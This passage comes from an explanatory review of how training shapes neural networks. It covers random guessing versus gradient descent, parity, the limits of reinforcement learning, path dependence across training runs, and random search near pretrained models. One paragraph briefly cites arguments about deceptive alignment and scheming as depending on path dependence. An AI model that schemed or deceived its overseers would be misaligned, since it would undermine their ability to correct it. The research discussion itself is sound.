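| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 / 17.5 | 11.3 / 6.1 | 5.4 / 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 / 25.6 | 15.5 / 14.9 | 11.5 / 11.7 |

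Every gap shrank between 30 and 300 images. Between 300 and 600, four of the twelve gaps grew: both gaps for the deeper network on MNIST, and the SGD gaps for the base and deeper networks on Fashion-MNIST. These increases are no larger than the variation between training runs, so they may be noise. The trained networks still did better in every case at 600 images.

The gap may narrow partly because it is measured in percentage points, and such gaps tend to shrink as both methods approach 100%. With the base network on MNIST, typical random solutions made 1.7 times as many errors as full gradient descent at 30 images and 2.2 times as many at 600, so the advantage of training grew by this measure. The ratio also rose for the other two networks on MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, it fell for all three networks, from 1.7 to 1.4 for the base one. The evidence that random solutions are catching up is therefore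 weaker than it appears from the table.

Full gradient descent beat SGD on average in 16 of the 18 comparisons, so the advantage over guessing does not depend on the noise from small batches. Geiping and colleagues also found that batch noise was unnecessary in their image network.

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the search matters most when data are scarce, because the networks that fit scarce data vary widely in quality and gradient descent finds unusually good ones. With more data, the networks that fit become more alike. The counts support this, since the peak in test accuracy became sharper with more data for every network. Similarly, in the digit experiments by Mingard and colleagues, training and guessing matched more closely as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

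Data size is therefore a plausible explanation for the conflicting results, but not yet an established one. The studies also differ in their tasks, networks and methods, and nobody has followed a single network from the point where training clearly generalises better to the point where typical random solutions do. The effect of width is also unsettled. Random solutions were more accurate in the wider network than in the base one in five of the six cases, by up to 2.4 points, which differs from what Peleg and Hein found.

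### From small networks to frontier models

Results from small networks can disprove general claims. The experiments with 16 images show that typical random solutions are not always as good as trained ones, and the theorem about width shows that the difference can be large even in a very simple model. The studies in which random solutions generalised well rule out the opposite claim, that networks generalise only because of gradient descent. None of these results measures how much of a frontier model's behaviour comes from the search.

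These experiments are too small to test directly whether language models found by guessing would generalise as well as trained ones. Yang and colleagues studied networks with at most a million weights. The longest run by Pakman and colleagues used 151,862 two-valued weights and 600 labelled images, and took about 27 days. A language model has billions of weights, each with many possible values, and is trained on far more data. Pakman and colleagues say they aimed to isolate basic geometric effects, not to model large-scale training.

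It is also unclear where frontier models would fall on the scale from scarce to plentiful data. What counts as plentiful probably depends on the task and the network. Pretraining uses enormous amounts of text, but its task is also much harder, so the amount of text alone doesn't show that the search matters little. Language models also usually finish pretraining with a loss well above zero, since nobody can predict text perfectly, whereas most of these studies compare networks that make no training errors. Post-training often uses much less data, but it starts from pretrained weights, so a comparison with fresh random draws does not apply to it directly.

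Test accuracy is also a limited measure of whether two methods produce the same behaviour. The test images in these studies come from the same collections as the training images. If a certain kind of situation makes up one in a million inputs, a random test set of 10,000 has a 99% chance of containing no examples of it. Two networks could therefore have identical test scores and always act differently in that situation. Mingard and colleagues went further than the other researchers by comparing individual functions, but they could tell them apart only by their answers to 100 test inputs or fewer.

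## What can gradient descent find, and what is out of its reach?

Gradient descent can find a solution only if the slopes along the way help indicate where it lies. Some rules are easy to state, and a network could represent them perfectly, but the slopes give a local search almost no guidance towards them. Reinforcement learning has a similar limit, because it can strengthen only behaviour that the model already produces at least occasionally.

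### A rule with almost no slope

The standard example is parity. The input is a row of n bits, each on or off, and the answer is whether an even or odd number of k particular bits are on. The learner sees inputs with their answers but isn't told which k bits count.

Parity is not a hard problem in itself. If n is 50 and k is 3, there are 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 possible sets of bits, and a computer can check them all in an instant. A wrong set gives the right answer for half of all inputs, so 30 random examples will almost certainly rule out every wrong set. For larger k, ordinary algebra finds the hidden set in roughly n³ steps, as long as the answers contain no errors.

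Parity is hard for a local search because a partly correct guess scores no better than a completely wrong one. Suppose the hidden bits are 1, 2 and 3, and the search tries 1, 2 and 4. The two rules agree only when bits 3 and 4 match, which is half the time, so a guess with two of the three bits right does no better than a coin flip.

A network adjusts weights instead of guessing sets, so its gradient might still contain some information about the hidden set. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) proved in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* that the gradient contains very little when the set is chosen at random from all possible sets. Such a set usually includes about half the bits, so k is near n/2.

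To see why, write each answer as +1 or −1 and use half the squared error as the loss. The slope for one weight is then

average of (output − answer) × s

where s is how fast the network's output for that input changes with the weight. Only the average of answer × s depends on the hidden bits. Now picture each function as an arrow with one coordinate for every possible input. Any two parity rules agree exactly half the time, which puts their arrows at right angles. There are 2^n of these arrows, enough to span the whole space, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squares of the 2^n possible hints add up to the average of s². For a random hidden set, the expected square of the hint is therefore

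(average of s²) / 2^n

With 50 bits, the hint is typically about 34 million times smaller than s. Noise would hide it unless the batch had on the order of 2^50 examples, as many as there are possible inputs. The argument works for any network design, so a bigger network doesn't help.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained networks wide enough to represent any parity rule. At around 30 bits, the networks still did no better than chance after a reasonable amount of training.

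Abbe and Sandon showed in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) that SGD can overcome this barrier and learn parities in a practical number of steps, given small enough batches and the right starting weights. The weights must be designed for the purpose, but they need not depend on the hidden bits. Small batches help because their gradients still reflect individual examples, and averaging over many examples loses this information.

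### Hidden progress

Parity is much easier when k is small. With three hidden bits out of 50, there are only 19,600 possible sets, so the same argument allows a hint as large as 1/140 of s, which a large but realistic batch could reveal. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) found that many kinds of network learn such rules. They tested inputs of up to 30 bits with two to four hidden, and also the 50-bit case with three hidden. In most designs, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell suddenly.

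The researchers found three pieces of evidence that SGD was not searching at random, even though a curve like this looks like a random search that eventually got lucky. If SGD were guessing sets at random, its first guess would be as likely to succeed as any other, so some runs would finish almost immediately, but none of a million runs did. The time to success also depended mainly on the starting weights, and runs from the same start with different batches took about equally long. A wider network should speed up a random search by trying more possibilities at once, but beyond a certain width the networks learned no faster.

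They traced the progress to small differences in slope. Take a single unit that adds up five bits, each +1 or −1, and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. All its weights start at 1, and the answer is the product of bits 1 and 2. If the loss is minus the answer times the output, the slope for weight 1 is minus the average of

bit 1 × bit 2 × bit 1

over all inputs, counting inputs with a negative sum as zero. Bit 1 cancels out, because its square is always 1, which leaves only bit 2. Bit 2 is more often +1 when the sum is positive, so the slope is not zero. It works out at −3/16. For weight 3, nothing cancels, and the slope is +1/16. Gradient descent therefore raises the weights of the two hidden bits and lowers the others, although this unit alone can't compute the rule.

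The difference between these slopes shrinks as the number of bits grows. In the network the researchers analysed, detecting it takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples for n bits with k hidden, ignoring logarithms. For 50 bits with four hidden, that is about 125,000 examples, ignoring constants, but the number soon becomes impractical as k grows.

The loss stays flat because the relevant weights have to grow together before they affect the answer. Barak and colleagues studied a simplified network in which the slope for each hidden bit's weight is the product of the other hidden bits' weights. Suppose three such weights start at 0.01, and each grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two. They reach 0.02 after 50 units of time, 0.1 after 90, and 1 after 99. The researchers proved that when the number of bits is large, this kind of network's error is at least 49% for nearly all of its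 training time.

In real runs, the largest change in any weight since the start of training rose gradually while the loss and accuracy were flat. This measure behaved differently in a network trained on noise.

A sudden jump in a model's ability is therefore not good evidence that training stumbled on the ability by chance, or that nothing relevant changed beforehand. Such a jump may still be hard to predict. The researchers chose their measure using a theory of this particular task, and someone watching a language model for an unknown ability would not have such a theory. Jumps also depend on the network's design, and in two of the designs they tested the error fell steadily.

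### Learning parity in steps

Parity becomes much easier to learn if training also rewards intermediate results. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) took a parity problem with 32 hidden bits among 64 and split it into 31 steps, each multiplying two numbers. The first 16 steps combine the hidden bits in pairs, the next eight combine those results, and so on. The network no longer has to find all 32 bits at once. At each step it has to find only two correct inputs, and each of them gives a detectable slope.

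A small Transformer trained only on final answers never did better than chance. One that received the correct earlier results at every step learned the whole rule. A third network had to use its own earlier results. Training corrected its steps, but it never learned to give the right final answer because its early mistakes spoiled the later steps. The problem went away when a check was added that switched off later steps until the earlier ones worked.

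The steps help in the same way as points for each completed block of switches. Here the researchers supplied the intermediate answers, whereas in reinforcement learning the model has to produce useful steps itself.

### Strengthening what the model already does

In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a scoring system gives each a reward, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. Tsilivis and others describe this as guess and check, but here the guesses are outputs, not settings of the weights. The weights still change by following a slope, called the policy gradient:

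gradient of average reward = average of (reward × gradient of log probability of the output)

The average on the right is over the model's own outputs. To see where the formula comes from, note that the average reward is the sum over all possible outputs of probability × reward, so its gradient is the sum of reward × gradient of probability. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so this sum is an average over the model's own outputs, which training can estimate by sampling.

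An output that never appears in the samples contributes nothing to the estimate of the slope. Suppose only one output earns a reward, and the model produces it once in a million tries. The true slope is tiny but not zero. But 99.9% of batches of 1,000 outputs don't include the rewarded one, and for those batches the estimate is exactly zero.

Many current methods compare several attempts at the same problem. GRPO, a widely used one, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the spread of rewards. If every attempt fails, all these differences are zero, so the problem provides no reward signal (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*). With eight attempts and a 1% chance of success on each, this happens 92% of the time. The signal also disappears when every attempt succeeds. *Composition-RL*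 (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) therefore combined existing problems into harder ones, which improved reasoning in models with 4 to 30 billion weights.

A rare behaviour can still spread quickly if the model produces it often enough to appear in samples. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained a Transformer to compute the parity of all 50 bits in its input. A quarter of the training examples showed the working, one bit at a time, and the rest gave only the answer. After more than 10 million examples, the model still did no better than chance when it always chose the most likely next symbol. When it instead sampled symbols according to their probabilities, it wrote out the working about a quarter of the time and then got the answer right.

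In the simplest version of their reinforcement learning, the model trains only on its own correct outputs. If it shows its working with probability p, a share p of its outputs are long and correct. Short answers are right half the time, so another (1 − p)/2 are short and correct. The share of long outputs in the next round is therefore

p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p / (1 + p)

The odds of a long output double each round, so a probability of 25% rises to 40%, then 57%, then 73%. Once the probability passes a third, the working also becomes the model's most likely output, and its accuracy jumps to 100%. A model that began at one in a million would need only 19 rounds to pass a third. If the probability began at zero, it would stay there. In the hardest multiplication task, the model had not learned from the worked examples during pretraining, and reinforcement learning then failed too.

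Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, worked out when a reward for the final answer strengthens the right intermediate steps. In their simplified model, training strengthens a step if taking it raises the chance of final success. If every correct step raises that chance by at least a fixed factor, training time grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. If the model has to learn the parity of n bits this way, starting with no preference between steps, the advantage of a correct step is only 1/2^(n−1), or about one in 560 trillion for 50 bits.

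They also give an example where reinforcement learning settles on a worse strategy. The model makes two choices, each A or B. Choosing A twice always earns a reward, choosing B twice earns one on half the prompts, and mixed choices earn nothing. Suppose the model chooses A with probability p each time. If its first choice is A, it succeeds with probability p. If its first choice is B, it succeeds with probability (1 − p)/2. The two probabilities are equal when p is 1/3. When p is lower, B succeeds more often, so training makes B more common until the model always chooses it and earns half the possible reward.

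### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

In 2025, researchers began to debate whether this limit holds in practice. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared language models before and after reinforcement learning on problems where a program can check the answer. It measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, so pass@256 includes many problems that the model rarely solves.

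These are their results for a model with 7 billion weights after 450 steps of GRPO:

| Problems | pass@1, before and after | pass@256, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 9.9% / 42.5% | 67.2% / 64.3% |
| New, from the same collection | 10.2% / 28.3% | 69.1% / 63.9% |
| MATH500, a separate test | 34.5% / 76.3% | 96.2% / 95.4% |

Training made the model much more reliable, but slightly reduced the range of problems it could solve at all. Given enough attempts at 30 competition problems, the original model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning mainly makes existing solutions more likely. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result, because when the researchers checked the hardest school maths problems that the original model had solved, 24 of 25 had at least one solution with valid working.

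The losses at 256 attempts are small, though, and took time to appear. After 150 steps, the trained model was slightly ahead of the original on MATH500, at 97.2%. In a sample of coding problems, one was solvable only after training. Yue and colleagues found that using 32 attempts per problem during training instead of eight helped somewhat. They left open whether the trained model would overtake the original with much more training.

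Some replies were more optimistic. Cai, Fang and colleagues cite studies in which reinforcement learning improved reasoning on measures that take the model's working into account, and another in which longer, carefully controlled training extended the range of problems the model could solve. According to Barzilai and colleagues, other experiments suggest that models can learn to combine skills from pretraining, but it is unclear how far they can learn completely new ones. A new combination can still be a real gain, since a model may be able to do each part but almost never combine them.

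Training on another model's solutions avoids the limit, because it provides slopes towards text that the model would not have written itself. Yue and colleagues found that this raised pass@k at every k they measured. Cai, Fang and colleagues combined it with reinforcement learning. In each of three rounds, they first trained the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems that it rarely or never solved, then continued with reinforcement learning. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher supplied the missing steps, so this doesn't show that reinforcement learning could have found them alone.

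These results do not set a fixed limit on reinforcement learning. Game-playing programs have gone from random moves to superhuman play without any human examples. A program that plays against an equal copy of itself wins about half its games, so it always gets a useful signal. A language model may get no useful signal from a problem far beyond its ability, because all its attempts may fail.

### What reachability means for prediction

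To predict that training will produce a behaviour, we need to show both that a model with that behaviour would score well and that a series of small changes leads to it, each of which improves the score or at least doesn't lower it. For example, a network that computes the parity of 25 hidden bits out of 50 would get a perfect score, but standard training on the answers would almost never find it.

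Real training often raises the loss for a while, so this rule doesn't hold for every update. Changes that leave the loss the same are also of limited help, because the slope doesn't push towards them. Noise or the side effects of other changes have to produce them, and a long series of them is unlikely to come together by chance.

It is also hard to show that a behaviour is out of reach. Another task can reward the steps that lead to it, as happened with parity in the worked examples, and a language model trains on a huge variety of tasks at once. A flat score doesn't prove that the behaviour is out of reach, because the weights may already be moving towards it. What training can reach also depends on where it starts. In the example with choices A and B, a model that starts by choosing A 30% of the time ends up always choosing B, while one that starts at 40% ends up always choosing A.

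## Does the route taken by training leave a mark on the finished model?

The route taken by training often affects the finished model, but ordinary tests can miss the effect. When researchers train the same network several times, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data, the finished models usually get similar scores on inputs like the training data. They sometimes behave very differently from one another on other kinds of input. It is unclear how much the largest models vary in this way, because the studies that repeat training many times use much smaller models.

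### High and low path dependence

Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. When path dependence is high, small changes to training can greatly change how the finished model generalises, but when it is low, different runs produce much the same model, whatever order the models learned things in.

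A model with two weights can show both. Suppose it outputs a × x₁ + b × x₂, and in the only training example both inputs are 1 and the correct output is 1. Any a and b that add up to 1 fit perfectly. The slope of the error is always the same for both weights, so gradient descent changes them by the same amount and the difference between them stays fixed. A run that starts with both weights at 0 ends with both at 0.5, while a run that starts with a at 0.8 and b at 0 ends with a at 0.9 and b at 0.1. If x₁ is then 1 and x₂ is 0, the first model outputs 0.5 and the second outputs 0.9.

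Weight decay gradually removes the effect of the starting point. With a step size of 0.1 and a decay of 0.01, the difference between the weights shrinks by 0.1% per step. A difference of 0.8 falls to about 0.29 after 1,000 steps and below 0.01 after 5,000. How much the training path affects the finished model can therefore depend on when training stops.

If path dependence is low, we can predict the result of training by comparing the possible finished models, for example by asking which are simplest or have the most volume, and ignore the order in which the model learned things. If it is high, we have to work out what the model learns first and how that affects what it learns next. Once a feature gets the training examples right, there is little slope towards any other way of getting them right, so whichever feature develops first may persist.

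Hebbar and Hubinger explain why path dependence matters for safety. If it is high, a test halfway through training is a better guide to the finished model, and early interventions have more lasting effects. But two developers with slightly different procedures could end up with models that generalise differently. If it is low, their models should be more alike, but a late change to training could remove a good property that a developer had found midway. Arguments about scheming also depend on this distinction, so Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* treats the two cases separately. Carlsmith notes in his report on scheming that the path may not matter if SGD in effect compares the finished models directly.

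Hebbar and Hubinger were mostly agnostic about which case applies to real models. They distinguished between how well a model's properties midway through training predict its final ones and how well the result of one training run predicts the result of another. They left open whether these two kinds of consistency trade off against each other.

One commenter on their post would have bet on "basically no path dependence" for most current designs. Another thought that path dependence probably varies between training processes, and pointed out that reinforcement learning often gives quite different results with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices. The reward example in the last section shows how this can happen, since a small difference in the starting probabilities of A and B decided which choice took over. The same commenter noted that low path dependence is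 hard to establish, because it requires showing that two models are equivalent on nearly all inputs.

### A hundred runs of BERT

The best-known evidence of path dependence comes from McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned BERT, an early Transformer language model, 100 times. In each run, they trained the pretrained model further to decide whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs all began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

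On new examples from the usual test, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two models gave the same answer on 93.1% of the examples. Two models with this accuracy but unrelated errors would agree on only about 72%.

The researchers then tested whether a model had learned to use the structure of sentences or a shortcut, which is to treat a sentence as implying any other sentence made from the same words. By the shortcut, "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". On examples with the subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Choosing at random between "implies" and "does not imply" would score 50%.

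Most of the variation was in one of the test's six main categories, which contains examples where this shortcut gives the wrong answer. Accuracy there ranged from about 5% to 55%, while accuracy in the other five categories was reasonably consistent. The models therefore differed mainly where the training data did not determine which rule to use, rather than at random across all unfamiliar examples.

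McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss landscape has many equally attractive local minima. Later work supports something close to this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that another study found that the models that handled these examples relatively well and those that relied on word overlap lie in separate basins. Wen and colleagues found no ridge between the pretraining checkpoints they compared, but those came from a single run. If a ridge separates the two groups of BERT models, more training on the same data may not turn one kind into the other.

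Some differences in score between runs are due only to which test questions happened to be chosen. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on another sentence task. For the smaller model, the standard deviation of the error rate between runs was 0.80 percentage points, but it would be an estimated 0.21 points with an unlimited supply of test questions. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so real differences between the fine-tuned copies accounted for only about 7% of the variance. For the larger model, the standard deviations were 2.24 points and an estimated 2.08 points, so real differences accounted for about 86%.

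This kind of luck can't explain a range from 0% to 66%. Even on a test with only 100 questions, it would give a standard deviation of at most five percentage points. The BERT result shows that nearly identical behaviour on familiar inputs doesn't guarantee similar behaviour on unfamiliar ones. To design a test that reveals the difference, someone first has to think of the rules it should distinguish.

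### Fifty runs from scratch

The BERT models shared their pretraining, so they can't show how much pretraining varies. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied this in *PolyPythias* with ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The runs used the same collection of text but different starting weights and batches. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent between runs of the same size. Only two of the 50 runs stood out, both at the largest size and both with spikes in the loss during training.

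The models agreed less on individual questions. To measure this, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. At the end of training, kappa between runs was about 0.5 on two science tests. If each question has four equally popular answers, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means that two models agree on 62.5% of questions. Two models with the same average score can therefore disagree on many questions.

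The models could disagree in this way even if they learned the same rules. Small models often give several answers similar probabilities, so a slight difference between two models can change which answer ranks highest. The BERT result is stronger evidence of different rules, because the errors there follow a known shortcut.

Van der Wal and colleagues also compared each model's final answers with its own earlier ones, which bears on the first of Hebbar and Hubinger's questions. At step 10,000 of 143,000, kappa was again about 0.5, so a model's own checkpoint predicted its final answers only about as well as a different finished run did. Later checkpoints predicted them better.

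The two failed runs give mixed evidence about whether failure can be detected early. Statistics of their weights began to differ from those of the other runs long before their test scores fell. But to predict final performance from these statistics, the researchers needed data from at least 120,000 steps, or 84% of the run.

Averages over many questions can also hide abilities that appear in only some runs. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes earlier findings that models of the same size often either solve a task reliably or fail it completely, depending on the seed. Larger models are more likely to succeed. Suppose 20% of small models solve a task with 90% accuracy and the rest score 25%. Their average is 38%, though no model scores near that. If 80% of larger models solve it, the average rises to 77% because a larger share of models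 have the ability. From the averages alone, this could be mistaken for an improvement in every model.

The paper then looked at when abilities appear, using Pythia models of the same five sizes with ten seeds each. It found that abilities appear abruptly and at random times, when a model learns the attention patterns that a task needs. An attention pattern determines which earlier words the model uses as it processes the current one. The parity experiments by Barak and colleagues also had sudden jumps, whose timing depended mainly on the starting weights. Longer training could remove the difference between runs if they differ only in timing, but it might not if an early solution blocks a later one.

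*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) proposes that small models have limited capacity, so abilities compete for it, and the starting weights and data order influence which ones the model learns. Repeating full pretraining many times would have cost too much, so the researchers took Qwen2.5 models with about 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, reset the upper layer to random values and continued training on mixtures of news and exam questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. The method approximates separate runs, but it keeps most of the original model, so it probably understates how much the results of full pretraining can vary.

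If training runs differ in which abilities they produce because those abilities compete for capacity, a large enough model may learn all of them. Runs might then differ in harder abilities that the larger model can only just learn. For those, the results of one run would poorly predict the results of another with the same design and data, even if the two had almost the same loss.

### Do separate runs learn the same features?

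Other evidence suggests that separate runs converge on similar representations, the patterns of internal activity that carry information in a model. Van der Wal and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read linguistic information, such as parts of speech and the names of people and places, from these patterns. Across seven tasks, the representations were similar in runs with different random seeds. The researchers measured how accurate the probes were and how simple a probe could be and still do the task. The second measure matters because earlier critics of the method had shown that an unrestricted probe can learn to give the right labels even from random representations.

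However, similar probe scores show only that the same information is about equally easy to extract. Two models could store that information differently or use it for different purposes. The probes also test for categories that linguists chose in advance, so if only one model had learned a feature outside those categories, the probes would miss it.

Comparing representations directly is difficult because two networks can have the same features in different units. A similarity measure that allows no translation between networks would treat two identical networks as different if someone had reordered the units in one of them. But allowing too much freedom in the translation makes the measure meaningless. For example, if each layer has 1,000 units and researchers compare the layers on 500 inputs, a linear translation can match almost any two layers perfectly, even if their features have nothing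 in common. Claims that representations converge therefore depend on the measure and the number of inputs used.

The order in which models learn some basic skills also seems consistent. An induction head is a part of a Transformer that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts that whatever came after it will come next again. A commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post cited induction heads as evidence against path dependence, because they form suddenly and at around the same point in training in models of many sizes, but added that the timing seems very sensitive to how the model encodes word positions. In the runs that van der Wal and colleagues studied, answers stopped being random after about 2 billion words and word fragments, close to when earlier research had found induction heads forming.

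Theory can sometimes predict the form of a representation without following the training run. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small Transformers on sequences that combined the outputs of five hidden processes. Each combination appeared as a single symbol, so nothing in the data marked the separate processes. A model could predict the next symbol by tracking every joint state of the five processes, which takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or by tracking each process separately, which takes 5 × 2 = 10. The models had room for more than ten dimensions, but their activity collapsed to about ten during training.

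The researchers then made the processes depend on each other, so that tracking them separately lost some information. The models still learned to track them separately first, and only gradually added dimensions to recover the lost information. This suggests that gradient descent favours separate representations for reasons that don't depend on chance events in a particular run. But it also means the model's form depends on how long training continues. The data were artificial, and it is unclear whether ordinary text divides into parts this neatly.

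Convergence is most useful for predicting features that the training data strongly favour. If every run learns the same grammar, we can expect a new run to learn it too. The BERT models probably shared many such features, since they had the same pretraining and gave mostly the same answers, but they used different rules where the training examples fit more than one.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

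Two models that behave alike on every input can still differ inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studied this with tiny networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so running it on every position produces the whole image. Researchers can also plot the activity of each unit inside the network at every position and view it as an image.

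Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm made random changes to the networks that produced them. The networks started small and grew, because the changes could add units and connections as well as alter weights. Users had no fixed target and could continue from pictures others had published.

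Kumar and colleagues took the evolved networks behind three Picbreeder images, a skull, a butterfly and an apple, and rearranged each into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. For each image, they then trained a network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to reproduce the picture. They call this SGD, although each step used all the pixels, so there was no batch noise. The trained networks produced almost identical images. All three attempts to train a network in the skull's original layout, which had fewer connections, got stuck.

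In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate units corresponded to the skull's overall shape and to its eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the internal patterns were irregular, and the two sides did not match until the final output. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network do the same job, such as drawing each side of the face, and entangled because parts that should be independent affect each other. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which does each job once and keeps different jobs separate.

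The researchers also changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture at each value. In the evolved skull network, one weight opened and closed the mouth, and another made the skull wink. In the apple network, one weight swung the stem from side to side. Changing weights in the trained networks usually distorted the whole picture and broke its symmetry. The researchers chose the examples in the paper to show both kinds of network at their best, and published the full set.

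The researchers tested whether the trained networks were just as orderly but spread each feature across many units. When they looked at the main directions of variation in each layer, the skull network appeared slightly more organised, but still far less so than the evolved one. They also changed weights along random directions, which removes any advantage from features that line up with single units, and the difference remained. Networks with a more standard type of unit gave similar results.

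Kumar and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the route. The skull's ancestors became symmetrical early, then began to look like a face, and only later became a skull. Each new picture could reuse structure from earlier ones. The network trained by gradient descent went directly towards the finished image and learned the two sides separately.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the route, because the two searches also differed in how they changed the weights, whether the network grew, and whether people guided the choices. People tend to like symmetry, so they may have selected for orderly networks without knowing it. An earlier experiment that the paper cites used the same kind of evolutionary algorithm, without human guidance, to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The resulting networks had more units and connections than the originals, which is weak evidence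 that having a fixed target matters more than the difference between evolution and gradient descent.

Three images are also a small sample, and they came from the most successful of thousands of discoveries on the site. The researchers judged the networks' organisation mainly by looking at pictures, without a numerical measure of disorder.

The study also provides little direct evidence about unfamiliar inputs, because both networks learned to give the right colour for every pixel. The difference between them appears when their weights change, so the study is more relevant to further training. If two models give the same answers but have different internal structures, the same post-training could affect them differently.

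### From pictures to large models

Kumar and colleagues treat the picture as an analogy for everything a language model can do. They suspect that large models also have fractured representations, especially of subjects with little training data. In one of their examples, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts but failed all three times with chickens, ducks and geese. They take this as a sign that it did addition in different ways for different objects. They also cite studies of the insides of language models, which found that models often do arithmetic with a collection of rough rules instead of a single general method.

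GPT-4 no longer made the mistake with the animals. It may have learned one general way of adding, or separate methods that covered more cases. Its answers alone can't show which. A general method should also work for unusual objects, while separate methods may fail where training data is sparse.

Kumar and colleagues themselves raise most of the objections to applying their result to large models. Language models have different designs, some of which may encourage more orderly representations. They also see many examples of each pattern. Learning that skulls are symmetrical does little for a network that has to draw only one, but it might help a network that has to draw millions. Kumar and colleagues suggest training networks on two, four or eight skulls to see whether the representation becomes more unified. Shai and colleagues' experiment supports this last objection, since ordinary gradient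 training separated the hidden processes when the data contained many combinations of them. By contrast, *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) applies the idea of fractured representations to deep learning in general, but as part of a philosophical argument, not a new test.

A later experiment shows that gradient descent can produce more orderly networks if the loss encourages them. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), two of whom also co-wrote the skull study, trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the main network's internal activity. They then trained the main network both to do its task and to be easy to compress. When the main network learned to draw the butterfly, its internal patterns were visibly more regular than those of a network trained in the usual way.

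They also tested the method on division modulo 97, arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 96. In a typical run with weight decay alone, a Transformer fitted the training problems in under 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to solve at least 99% of the held-out ones. With the best version of the added term, the median run took about a twelfth as many steps. This count doesn't include training the second network.

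Sheppard and colleagues found some evidence that orderly representations help a network generalise sooner. But they changed the loss as well as the route, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of the route. The ordinary network also solved the held-out problems eventually, so its poor results on new inputs early in training did not predict how the finished model would behave.

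## Does random search work once a model has been pretrained?

Random search can raise a pretrained language model's scores on tasks it can already partly do. Trying small random changes to the weights and keeping the best ones matches reinforcement learning on some tests, although much of the gain comes from combining the answers of many changed models by vote. The same method achieves almost nothing on an untrained network. Different searches can reach similar scores on a task while changing the model's other abilities in different ways.

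### Guessing near a trained model

In 2001, the AI researchers Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio wrote that random guessing "cannot be viewed as a reasonable learning algorithm". They knew that guessing solved some standard test problems of the time, but thought this showed the problems were too easy. Their conclusion still holds for untrained networks, because Scherlis and Belrose's estimate suggests there is almost no chance of drawing even a small trained language model at random.

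Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, changed the starting point. Instead of drawing all the weights afresh, they took a pretrained model and added a small random number to every weight. They define the solution density as the probability that such a change raises the model's score by at least a chosen margin m:

density(m) = P(score after the change ≥ original score + m)

This density plays the role of p in the 1/p rule, so a density of 1% means 100 guesses on average.

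In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, the share of random changes that matched or beat the model's original score rose steadily with model size. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it rose from none of 500 changes for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, where the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%. Part of this rise may only be because larger models tolerate noise better, since a change with no real effect on ability would match or beat the original score about half the time by luck. But the share of changes that improved the score by at least 5 points also grew with model size.

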